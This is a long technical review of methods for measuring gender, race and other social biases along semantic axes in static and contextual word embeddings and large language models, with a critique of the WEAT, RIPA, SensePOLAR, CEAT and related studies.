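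It is less clear how much of the remaining pattern is about gender. The most female words included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male ones included *rookie* and *training camp*. A program could separate many of these by topic, because words about sport resemble one another whether or not writers associate sport with men. A useful control would take the most extreme words on an unrelated axis, remove that axis and check whether the words still cluster, but Gonen and Goldberg don't report one. Topic can still stand in for gender, for example if a program that screens CVs learns to prefer words from men's sports. The clustering doesn't show whether such associations cause bias in programs that use the embeddings.

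Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation. Their proof that debiasing works covers only the word pairs that define the direction, so making a word neutral between *man* and *woman* doesn't guarantee it is neutral between *policeman* and *policewoman*. The proof also requires removing every direction the pairs span, instead of only the first principal component.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, argue that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they duplicated the sentences containing *boy* and retrained GloVe, the difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, and its direction changed noticeably relative to the other gender pairs. They therefore removed one of the embedding's largest principal components before removing the gender direction. On their largest set of words, this reduced clustering accuracy to 59.5%, compared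 with 68.1% after ordinary hard debiasing.

This improvement is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues used clustering accuracy both to choose which component to remove and to judge the result. They tried removing each component in turn and chose the one that gave the lowest accuracy. They didn't show that this component represents frequency. Their experiments also suggest that the original finding depends on how researchers debias the embeddings. In their word2vec test with 500 words of each gender, ordinary hard debiasing left an accuracy of 74.3%, far below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%.

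A drawback of removing more directions is that more of each word's nearest neighbours change, as Kresin and colleagues found when removing components of their gender pairs.

### More than two groups

Categories such as race and religion don't reduce to two poles. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer's SAME score handles several groups by choosing one as a reference and subtracting its average vector from the average vector of each other group. The resulting directions, with their overlaps removed, define a subspace. A word's score is the length of its projection onto this subspace, from 0 to 1. With two groups, the underlying score is the cosine between the word's vector and the difference of the pole averages, a measure SemAxis had used six years earlier.

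The total is a length and has no sign, so it shows that a word is closer to some groups than to others but not which ones. The word's separate coordinates show which, though always relative to the reference group. The total also tends to rise with the number of groups, so totals for gender and religion need separate baselines. In 300 dimensions, a random word would typically score about 0.06 with two groups and 0.12 with five.

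Intersecting identities, such as being both Black and a woman, are harder to represent. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure bias against such identities in static embeddings. Their study of debiasing combines the vectors for a gender word and a race word, either by adding them or by joining them end to end into one vector with twice as many dimensions.

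Addition has a built-in limit. For any axis a,

(woman + Black) · a = woman · a + Black · a

Apart from rescaling, the combined score is the sum of the separate scores. Joining the vectors end to end gives the same sum if the axis is repeated in both halves. Neither method can therefore detect a stereotype that applies to Black women but not to Black people or women in general. Names or phrases that refer specifically to Black women could capture it, because their vectors come from what people write about this group, but they may be rare enough to bring back the problem of frequency.

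### Choosing words to get a result

Ethayarajh and colleagues show how easily an analyst can manipulate the WEAT when each set contains only one word. *Door* scores as more male than *curtain* when the pole words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female when they are *man* and *woman*. Both results have the largest possible effect size, 2, and a p-value of 0.

These statistics are uninformative when each group has only one word. The standard deviation of two numbers is always half the difference between them, so the effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is always 2 or −2. *Dog* and *cat* got an effect size of 2 from a difference of only 0.001. The p-value is also uninformative, because there are only two ways to assign two words to two groups.

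Larger sets make this kind of manipulation much harder. Two groups of eight words, as in some of the original tests, can be redivided in 12,870 ways. The choice of words still matters, as the work on published word lists showed, but less than in the *door* example. Reporting the average association difference alongside the effect size would expose cases like *dog* and *cat*.

Their second objection applies to sets of any size. Cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in word2vec a vector's length depends on the word's frequency. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with the vectors of two pole words, whose lengths are 2 and 2.5. Its cosines with them are 0.5 and 0.4, so the word appears to lean towards the first. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this would rarely matter for gender because paired words have similar frequencies. *Boy* and *girl* do have similar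 frequencies in Wikipedia, but *he* is more than three times as common as *she*.

They propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) instead. For one pair of pole words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the axis. RIPA doesn't rescale the word vectors to length 1. For word2vec under ideal conditions, it equals

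constant × log [ P(w near x) / P(w near y) ]

where the constant depends only on the pole words. This is again the ratio that Turney and Littman used, so RIPA makes it possible to compare an embedding with the text behind it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the strength of gender associations in Wikipedia text with their strength in word2vec vectors trained on that text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. The association of *nurse* with women rose from 0.190 to 1.047. The researchers suggest that this happens because *nurse* shares many contexts with female words, in addition to appearing near them.

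This could mean that axis scores exaggerate the stereotypes in a text, but some of the increase may come from how the stereotyped words were selected. They came from analogies that Bolukbasi's team had found in another word2vec embedding, and words chosen because they look gendered in one embedding will probably look more gendered in a similar embedding than in the raw counts.

RIPA's claimed robustness to the choice of pole words holds only if all the pairs differ by nearly the same vector. In Zhang's tests, *surgeon* changed sides when the pair changed. A longer word vector can also produce a larger score at the same angle. RIPA has no significance test, because the vectors don't record how many occurrences each association is based on. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA needs paired pole words and scores words individually, so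 it isn't suited to associations that are a problem only in aggregate. That study calculates RIPA for every gender pair in ten embeddings and reports the minimum, median and maximum, a practice that would improve any axis score.

RIPA has not replaced the WEAT. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes RIPA as theoretically more robust but uses the WEAT because it is more common.

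### Which scores can be compared?

Researchers often compare bias between embeddings, for example before and after debiasing. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues propose two requirements for scores used this way in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. A score is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the pole words. It is trustworthy if it is zero only when a word is equally similar to both poles, or, for a score that covers many words, only when every word is.

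| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Association difference | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| DirectBias | Yes | No |
| SAME (cosine with the difference of pole averages) | Yes | Yes |

The association difference fails the first requirement because it can't exceed the length of the axis. Schröder and colleagues measured this length for 25 gender pairs in ten language models and found values from 0.198 to 5.206. The range is partly an artefact. The formula requires all vectors to have length 1, which limits the axis to a length of 2, so the researchers can't have rescaled the vectors for this measurement. Even with rescaled vectors, the length of the axis limits the association difference, and dividing by that length solves the problem.

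The WEAT effect size, d, is zero whenever two groups of words lean equally far in the same direction. For example, d is zero if doctors and nurses both lean male to the same degree. This is reasonable for a test that compares groups, but it means a d of zero doesn't show that an embedding is unbiased.

The effect size, d, isn't a precise measure of separation either. Suppose four stereotypically female jobs have association differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and four male jobs have the negatives of those values. The groups don't overlap, and d is 1.56. If the female jobs instead have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1, and the male jobs again have the negatives, the groups overlap slightly but d rises to 1.61. Schröder and colleagues saw the same thing with real job titles.

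DirectBias fails when the first principal component captures a difference other than the intended one, as in the earlier example with royalty. In the language model BERT, two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the component. Computing the cosine between the component and each pair's difference vector would detect this problem.

Even when both requirements are met, the same score can mean different things in different embeddings. A random word typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with an axis in 50 dimensions but only 0.06 in 300, so a score of 0.15 is unremarkable in the smaller embedding. Contextual vectors are also unevenly spread, which makes their scores harder to compare. A fairer comparison would express each score relative to those of random words in the same embedding.

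### Different vectors for the same text

Even the same text and training method don't determine a unique set of cosines. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, NeurIPS 2019) points out that word2vec and GloVe fit only the dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. If an analyst doubles the first coordinate of every word vector and halves the first coordinate of every neighbour vector, those dot products stay the same. The new vectors fit the text equally well, but the cosines between words change.

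The invented example with *she* (0.6, 0.8), *he* (−0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* (0.28, 0.96) shows how much this can matter.

| Change to every word vector | *Nurse* | *She* − *he* | Axis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.28, 0.96) | (1.2, 0) | 0.28 |
| Double the first coordinate | (0.56, 0.96) | (2.4, 0) | 0.50 |
| Subtract half the second coordinate from the first | (−0.20, 0.96) | (1.2, 0) | −0.20 |

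All three versions of the embedding fit the text equally well if the neighbour vectors are changed to match, yet *nurse* leans female in two and male in the third. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling always leave every cosine unchanged. In 300 dimensions, describing all the other possible changes takes 45,149 numbers.

Carrington and colleagues stretched or shrank each coordinate of a word2vec embedding and raised its rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.700 to 0.797. They chose 300 stretching factors to fit a test with 353 word pairs, so the improvement might not carry over to new words, as they acknowledge. The result still shows that equally valid versions of an embedding can differ considerably in how well they match human judgments.

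Training doesn't seem to produce these versions at random. The original GloVe vectors matched human ratings better than most of the randomly transformed versions that Carrington's team generated. Bolukbasi's team also found that occupation scores from word2vec and GloVe agreed closely, which would be surprising if cosines were arbitrary. Training starts from small random vectors and adjusts word and neighbour vectors in similar ways, which probably makes some solutions more likely than others. The scores are more stable as a result, but that stability comes from the training procedure rather than the text.

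RIPA has this problem too. Its link to word counts depends on the neighbour vectors being a scaled copy of the word vectors, which fitting the text doesn't guarantee.

Carrington and colleagues suggest requiring the word vectors to spread equally in every direction, which determines all the cosines. An analyst can transform any finished embedding this way and check whether the important scores keep their sign and order. An analyst can also build the axis from the neighbour vectors of the pole words and take its dot product with a word's ordinary vector. The changes described here don't affect this dot product, because it uses only the dot products that training fits to the text. But published embeddings often leave out the neighbour vectors, so this second method usually requires training a new embedding.

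## How is an axis built when a word's vector changes with its sentence?

Models such as BERT compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so neither *beautiful* nor *ugly* has a single vector to use in the subtraction. To build an axis, an analyst has to collect sentences containing the pole words, average the vectors at each pole, and subtract one average from the other. The axis therefore depends on the choice of sentences and on several settings that static embeddings don't have, but the analyst can now score a single mention of a word.

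### One word, many vectors

BERT was trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word from the text before it. Both split rarer words into pieces and pass the pieces through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller versions. Each layer gives every piece a new vector, of 768 numbers in those versions, that reflects the rest of the sentence (in GPT-2, only the part that comes before). Getting one vector for *receptionist* therefore requires choosing which layer to use and how to combine the vectors of the word's pieces.

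*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. Vectors for the same word were less alike in higher layers. On average, a single fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. The words that varied most included *the*, *of* and *to*, which have few distinct meanings, so the variation seems to come from the variety of sentences a word appears in. Reducing a word to one vector therefore discards much of this variation, but the resulting vector can still be useful. Fixed vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from the contextual ones beat GloVe and fastText on many standard tests.

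Researchers don't agree on how to combine a word's layers and pieces into one vector. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of bias in many languages, found that averaging all the layers and all the pieces gave the most sensitive association test. But a method that finds larger biases isn't necessarily more accurate. Some other teams use only the last piece and the top layer, while others average the pieces and join the vectors from the last four layers end to end.

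### The narrow cone

Contextual vectors also occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates with extreme values. They calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine, then removed the largest contributor and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

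| Model and layer | Average cosine of random words | Share from one coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |

In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates largely determines the cosine similarity between words. Timkey and van Schijndel found that such coordinates vary with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, and that they affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found extreme coordinates in the last layer of many modern language models and linked them to a tendency to predict frequent words.

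The effect on an axis score is easy to see if the earlier example gets a third coordinate that is close to 10 for every word:

- she = (0.6, 0.8, 10)
- he = (−0.6, 0.8, 10.5)
- nurse = (0.28, 0.96, 10)

The axis she − he is now (1.2, 0, −0.5). Most of the large coordinate cancels in the subtraction, but the word being scored still has all of it. The score of *nurse* falls from 0.28 to −0.36, which is on the male side. Any word with a third coordinate of 10 and an ordinary part of length 1 would score between −0.47 and −0.29, so all such words would look male, with little difference between them.

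One remedy is to subtract the average vector of a large sample of words. If that average is (0, 0, 10), *nurse* becomes (0.28, 0.96, 0) and its score rises to 0.26. Subtraction doesn't help with a coordinate that also varies far more than the others. Z-scoring deals with both problems by replacing each coordinate x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the coordinate's average in the sample and σ is its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines matched human judgments of word similarity better after this step.

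Researchers disagree about whether the cone is a defect. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that models trained for particular tasks performed better when their vectors were spread less evenly. According to *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), the tasks that benefit from a more even spread are those that need graded judgments of similarity. Axis scores are judgments of this kind, so the case for correcting them is fairly good. The correction can change results considerably. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), most sets of cosines had a rank correlation above 0.85 with their z-scored versions, but the correlation was 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences.

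### Sentences that fit only one pole

*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) builds 723 axes for BERT. It expands each pole with synonyms and similar adjectives from WordNet, almost ten per pole on average. SemAxis uses nearest neighbours instead, which can bring in the wrong sense. On an axis between *green* and *experienced*, for example, the neighbours of *green* include *red* but not *inexperienced*.

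Opposites fit many of the same sentences, which makes their vectors similar. "The soup was hot" works just as well with *cold*, while "the hot stove burned her hand" does not. Lucy and colleagues looked for sentences of the second kind:

1. They collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each adjective.
2. They hid the adjective and had BERT estimate how probable its synonyms and antonyms were in the gap.
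3. They discarded sentences in which the antonyms were more probable on average.
4. From the rest, they kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable.
5. They averaged the adjectives' vectors at each pole and subtracted one average from the other.

BERT can make these predictions only for words that it stores as a single piece. If a pole had no such words, the researchers used random sentences for that axis. They joined the outputs of the last four layers, which gives 3,072 numbers per word. They calculated the averages and standard deviations for z-scoring from about 370,000 words of Wikipedia text.

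They checked each axis with their leave-one-out test, which measures the cosine between the omitted adjective and the axis built from the rest. They reversed the sign for one pole so that a positive cosine always means the adjective is on its own pole's side. A pole's consistency is the average of its adjectives' cosines, and an axis counts as consistent if neither pole's average is negative.

| Vectors | Mean consistency | Consistent axes out of 723 |
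|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, z-scored | 0.133 | 512 |

The full method has a clearly higher mean consistency than GloVe, but it produces only nine more consistent axes, and about three in ten still fail. Without z-scoring, BERT does no better than GloVe even with chosen sentences. Z-scoring adds about 75 consistent axes and choosing sentences adds about 44, so the simple rescaling helps more than the elaborate search. (Z-scoring GloVe slightly lowered its consistency, to 0.098.)

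Even the lead of nine is uncertain. If all the chosen sentences for a pole contain the same adjective, none can be left out, so Lucy and colleagues set the consistency to 0. Such a pole passes by their definition, and they don't report how often this happened. The higher mean also comes from an easier test, because the vectors for the omitted adjective come from chosen sentences too. Testing the omitted adjective in ordinary sentences would be harder and closer to how people use an axis.

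GloVe performed worst on axes of direction, such as east–west and left-handed–right-handed. The BERT versions also performed poorly on direction, and on separating *lower-class* from *upper-class*. Class was already a weaker axis than gender in Kozlowski's survey, and a sociologist can't assume that a newer model will measure it better.

### Occupations, and a "person" in their place

Lucy and colleagues next tested the consistent axes on 300 occupations in eleven categories, using 3,015 sentences from the occupations' Wikipedia pages. For each category, they listed the poles with the highest scores. Mathematical occupations were closest to a pole containing *enumerable* and *calculable*, and one of the top poles for government occupations contained *political* and *governmental*.

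Three students ranked the lists from the five methods by how closely they related to each category, without knowing which method had produced each list. The z-scored axes from chosen sentences had an average rank of 1.97, where 1 is best, compared with 2.64 for z-scored axes from random sentences and 3.49 for GloVe. This is the best evidence that the method improves on static axes, though it comes from only 33 rankings. A list could also rank well through any connection in meaning. The top pole for health occupations contained *unhealthy* and *asthmatic*, which are closely related to medicine but don't describe doctors.

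In a harder test, Lucy and colleagues checked whether the axes can detect a difference in context when the word stays the same. The associations BERT learned for *nurse* from its training text can outweigh what a particular sentence says about a nurse, so they replaced every occupation with *person* and computed the vector for *person* in each sentence. A static embedding would give *person* the same vector every time.

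At first the replacement word dominated the results, so all the categories had similar top poles. The researchers then estimated the average score of *person* across occupational sentences and looked for axes on which one category differed significantly from that average. Mathematics still moved towards *calculable*, and sports sentences moved towards *gymnastic* and *sporty*, though this was only the third-largest shift. Oddly, agriculture moved most towards *boneless* and engineering towards *coeducational*.

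The students again ranked the full method best of the four on average, at 2.15, but the next best had 2.49 and the margins of error overlap. The test shows that a sentence has some effect on the vector of a neutral word, but not that choosing the sentences for the poles makes this effect easier to detect.

### Fourteen years of forums

Lucy and colleagues then applied the axes to the "manosphere", a group of mostly male online communities known for hostility to women. Their collection contains more than two billion words and word pieces from 60 Reddit forums and seven forums outside Reddit, covering November 2005 to December 2019. It includes early communities of pick-up artists and men's rights activists, and later ones such as incels ("involuntary celibates") and Men Going Their Own Way. For comparison, they used Reddit forums for ordinary advice on dating and relationships.

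They first studied the words themselves, grouping 1,482 terms that mostly referred to women by when each was most popular. Terms from the later waves scored closer to *detestable* on the lovable–detestable axis and closer to *dirty* on the clean–dirty axis. Many of these terms are insults, so the shift mainly shows that the communities adopted harsher names for women.

To score the context separately from the words used for women, the researchers replaced 287 of those words with *person* or *people* and scored up to 1,000 uses a month. Contexts in the manosphere scored as more *detestable*, *sickening* and *dirty* than those in ordinary relationship forums. The gap was especially wide from late 2017 to mid-2019, when the incel movement was at its height. The gap persisted after Reddit banned its main incel forum in November 2017, but the collection includes forums outside Reddit that the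 ban didn't affect.

Scoring single mentions lets readers look at the posts behind a result. On the lovable–detestable axis, a post about "evil people" scored 0.244 towards *detestable*, while a post that appears to be from a parent praising two little girls scored −0.156. The overall trend also fits earlier studies, which found more misogyny in the later communities by counting hateful words or using software to detect abuse. Lucy and colleagues don't report human ratings of individual posts, so it is unclear how often a single score is right.

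They also compared ordinary words with words the communities had coined, such as *foids* (from "female humanoids") for women. They replaced both with *people* and trained a program to guess the original word from the axis scores. The axes that helped most to distinguish *foids* from *women* included good–evil and meaningful–meaningless, but also empirical–theoretical and blond–brunet. They presented three axes that were both highly ranked and relevant, and on these the coined words appeared in more dehumanising contexts. The finding is plausible, but selecting the relevant axes afterwards makes the pattern look more consistent than it was.

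### Opposite senses instead of opposite words

A static embedding gives *black* one vector for both the colour and the ethnic group, which spoiled the race axis in Kozlowski's study of historical books. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining each pole as one sense of a word, using WordNet, which lists senses separately and gives example sentences for many of them. The researchers took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses with examples on both sides, ran the examples through BERT and averaged the vectors for each sense. They subtracted one average from the other to get each axis, then computed a word's coordinates on all the axes jointly, as in the original POLAR. Finally, they subtracted the coordinates of the average word to counter the clustering of BERT's vectors in a narrow cone.

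On the black–white axis for ethnicity, the positions of nationalities and celebrities mostly matched their ethnicity, while *coal* and *milk* were near the middle. On the black–white axis for colour, words such as *coal* and *snow* were far apart. The method also separated two senses of *right*. In "he went to the right", the left–right axis for direction had the largest coordinate of any axis, and the wrong–right axis for correctness ranked 44th. In "his argument is right", correctness ranked first and direction 38th.

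The method depends heavily on WordNet's chosen example sentences. Engler and colleagues say one suitable example is usually enough to represent a sense, but some of the examples are wrong. WordNet illustrates *undock* with "we docked at noon", which describes the opposite action. A pole built from that sentence alone would point the wrong way, so the researchers recommend checking the pairs by hand.

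They repeated POLAR's test, in which three judges per word pick the five most relevant of ten axes, using 15 words instead of 100.

| Top choices | SensePOLAR | Original POLAR | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.667 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.420 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.004 |

Agreement is well above chance, but no better than with static vectors. Engler and colleagues give the second figure as about 65% in their text but 0.558 in their table. The test used only 15 words, so the differences between the two versions mean little. In a separate test, judges saw a word's top ten axes and chose which of two senses the word had. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, but the researchers had again picked the words.

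Engler and colleagues also measured how performance changes when a program uses SensePOLAR coordinates instead of BERT's own vectors. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, most results changed little. The largest losses were on rating how similar two sentences are, where the score fell from 89.0 to 84.2, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another in a small dataset, where accuracy fell from 63.2% to 59.9%. Accuracy on recognising sentiment fell by only 0.1 points. They conclude that SensePOLAR makes vectors interpretable without compromising performance, but this overstates the results on the two tasks with larger losses. As with the original POLAR, the small losses elsewhere are weak evidence about whether the axes measure what their names describe.

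One example of bias analysis used a pair of sentences, the second of which calls a group criminals, and compared the vectors for *Hispanic* and *American* in the first. The documented–undocumented axis was among those on which the two words differed most, with *Hispanic* nearer to *undocumented*. This could reflect a stereotype, but it could also reflect the sentence about criminals, because BERT's vectors depend on the whole input. A fairer test would use many neutral sentences and compare *Hispanic* with words for other ethnic groups instead of a nationality.

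### Association tests with sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the WEAT instead of building named axes. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the WEAT's words into simple templates, such as "This is Katie" and "This is a friend", takes one vector for each whole sentence, and applies the WEAT's association difference and effect size to those vectors.

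SEAT's results were erratic. In BERT, the p-value for linking mathematics with men and the arts with women was 0.00001, but 0.14 when science replaced mathematics. In ELMo, the p-values for three tests of European American and African American names fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001 as the word lists got shorter, although shorter lists should have given weaker evidence. May and colleagues concluded that the models may not represent the words in a list as examples of one concept, that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, and that cosine may be unsuitable for these vectors. They warned that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence.

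Tan and Celis, in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the word within the sentence. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with real sentences from 500 million Reddit comments. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks a random sentence for each word in a WEAT, computes the effect size, and repeats this 10,000 times with new sentences. Since a WEAT compares average positions on an axis, each repetition in effect builds a new axis from the sentences drawn. CEAT uses ordinary sentences and measures how much the effect size varies, whereas Lucy and colleagues look for sentences that separate the poles.

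CEAT combines the effect sizes dᵢ into a weighted average,

combined effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

The weight vᵢ is 1 / (Vᵢ + T), where Vᵢ is the variance of the words' association differences within one repetition and T is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between repetitions. Repetitions with less internal variation therefore get more weight.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
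| Flowers (vs insects) with pleasant words | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments (vs weapons) with pleasant words | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European (vs African) American names with pleasant words | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male (vs female) names with career words | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

GPT-2's low scores for names could mean that the test works poorly on that model. Guo and Caliskan instead conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four models. Almost everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, so a working test should detect both associations. In the first two rows, GPT-2 shows hardly any difference between flowers and insects, and the association for instruments and weapons is reversed. Guo and Caliskan took GPT-2's vectors from the top layer, where three coordinates make up 97% of the average cosine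 between random words, and they don't mention correcting for this.

The p-values don't help to decide. Almost all are below 10⁻³⁰, even for tiny effects, because the calculation treats 10,000 draws from the same model and word lists as if they were separate studies. Five tests that were significant with 10,000 draws were not significant with 1,000, although the effects changed by less than 0.1. The spread of the 10,000 effect sizes is more informative because it shows how often a stereotype disappears or reverses when the same words appear in other sentences, which a single SEAT result can't show.

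### Unpleasant people or unpleasant events?

Context can show which sense of *black* a writer means, but not how a word is related to a pole of an axis. For example, SensePOLAR places *doctor* close to *guilty* on the innocent–guilty axis. Engler and colleagues suspect this is because guilty doctors make better news stories than innocent ones. Lucy and colleagues call embedding distances a "foggy window" because of this limitation.

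They raise the problem for their own study of the forums. If the contexts around *women* lie close to *unpleasant*, the writers may find women unpleasant, may be describing unpleasant things that happen to women, or both. A support group for victims of violence could get the same score as a forum whose members despise women. Replacing *women* with *people* doesn't help, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

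Lucy and colleagues suggest reading the sentences at the extreme ends of an axis, or counting only the verbs and adjectives grammatically tied to the word for the person. The grammatical approach would distinguish "cruel women" from "cruelty to women", but such verbs and adjectives are often too rare to measure. It would also miss associations that depend on the whole sentence, like the one between *calculable* and a person who uses "an extensive knowledge of mathematics" at work.

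## Do semantic axes hold in large language models?

Subtracting the vectors of opposite words still gives usable axes in large language models. In studies from 2025 and 2026, words' positions on such axes agreed with human ratings about as well as they had in older embeddings. With a language model, unlike a static embedding, a researcher can also move a word along an axis and see whether the model's answers change. But a model contains several sets of vectors, and training doesn't fix the angles between them.

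### Where the vectors come from

A generative model looks up each token (a word or a piece of one) in a table of input embeddings. Its layers then add information from the context, and the model compares the final vector with a table of output embeddings to predict the next token.

| Source | What one vector represents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | A token, whatever the sentence | Many words have no vector of their own |
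| Output embeddings | A token as a possible next word | The same |
| Hidden states | A token in one sentence, at one layer | The analyst has to choose sentences and a layer |
| Separate text-embedding models | A whole text, which can be a single word | Some are available only through a company's online service |

The input table is the part of a large language model most like word2vec, since its vectors are the same in every sentence. But its entries are tokens, not words. Meta's LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so an analyst can't look up a single vector for the word. The French word *est* has an entry, but the same token also begins *estuary* and *estrange*.

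Hidden states represent every word in context, but Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that static embeddings are often still better for measurement, because hidden states mix meaning with syntax, punctuation and capitalization, and it is unclear which layer to measure. The choice of layer may matter less for some purposes than for others. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that most of the information about relations such as antonymy lies in the middle layers, but the best layer beat the average layer by only 0.02 to 0.07 in accuracy.

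### Twenty-eight axes and three dimensions

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested axes in the input tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. To build an axis for each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, rescaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. They computed the cosine between each of 301 word vectors and every axis.

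The correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the scores share 9% to 49% of their variation with the ratings. Results for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were somewhat weaker. The survey took its words from the 1958 study by Jenkins and colleagues. They had chosen words that varied widely in earlier psychological tests, which makes high correlations easier to reach. An embedding of 1950s books had given broadly similar results on nearly the same words. Although the two comparisons used different scales and ratings, there is no sign that newer models have made axis scores much more accurate.

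The 28 axes overlap heavily. Three principal components account for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' scores. If the axes were unrelated, three components would account for about 11%, or perhaps 16% allowing for chance in a sample of 301 words. The largest component runs from bad to good, as in Osgood's surveys. The second differs from Osgood's potency dimension because its main axes are blank–colorful and bland–savory. The third roughly matches his activity dimension.

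In bias research, a group's score on kind–cruel may therefore mostly reflect whether people write about it favourably, and have little to do with kindness in particular. Pairs of axes with higher cosines in Gemma tended to be pairs of scales that people also rated similarly, with a correlation of 0.76, so the overlap isn't an accident of the model.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with hidden states. They put 360 words into four prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and prompts. On 32 axes, correlations with the ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 70 billion. They chose layers where preliminary tests had shown clear structure, so other layers might do worse. Averaging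 over the whole prompt also adds much the same vector to every word, which shifts the zero point more than it changes the ranking.

### Is the ordinary dot product the wrong one?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that cosines between a model's vectors may have no particular meaning. A model's probability for the next word y after a context x is proportional to

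exp( h(x) · u(y) )

where h(x) is the final hidden state and u(y) is the word's output vector. Training depends only on these probabilities. As with word2vec and GloVe, stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other to match changes the cosines but not the predictions.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the subtraction is unaffected, because a difference vector changes along with the word vectors that define it. The ambiguity arises when an analyst computes an angle or a length.

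One kind of score avoids it. For any context x,

h(x) · ( u(she) − u(he) ) = log [ P(she | x) / P(he | x) ]

A value of 1.1 means that the model assigns *she* three times the probability of *he* as the next word. This measure is similar to the ratio that GloVe fits, but it scores a context, so placing *nurse* and *surgeon* on a common scale requires sentences about them.

To compare words with words, Park and colleagues add a principle: concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist. They also assume that knowing whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French reveals little about its gender. These assumptions still leave some freedom, and the researchers choose the simplest option:

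⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

Here C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is equivalent to "whitening" the vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product. Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction.

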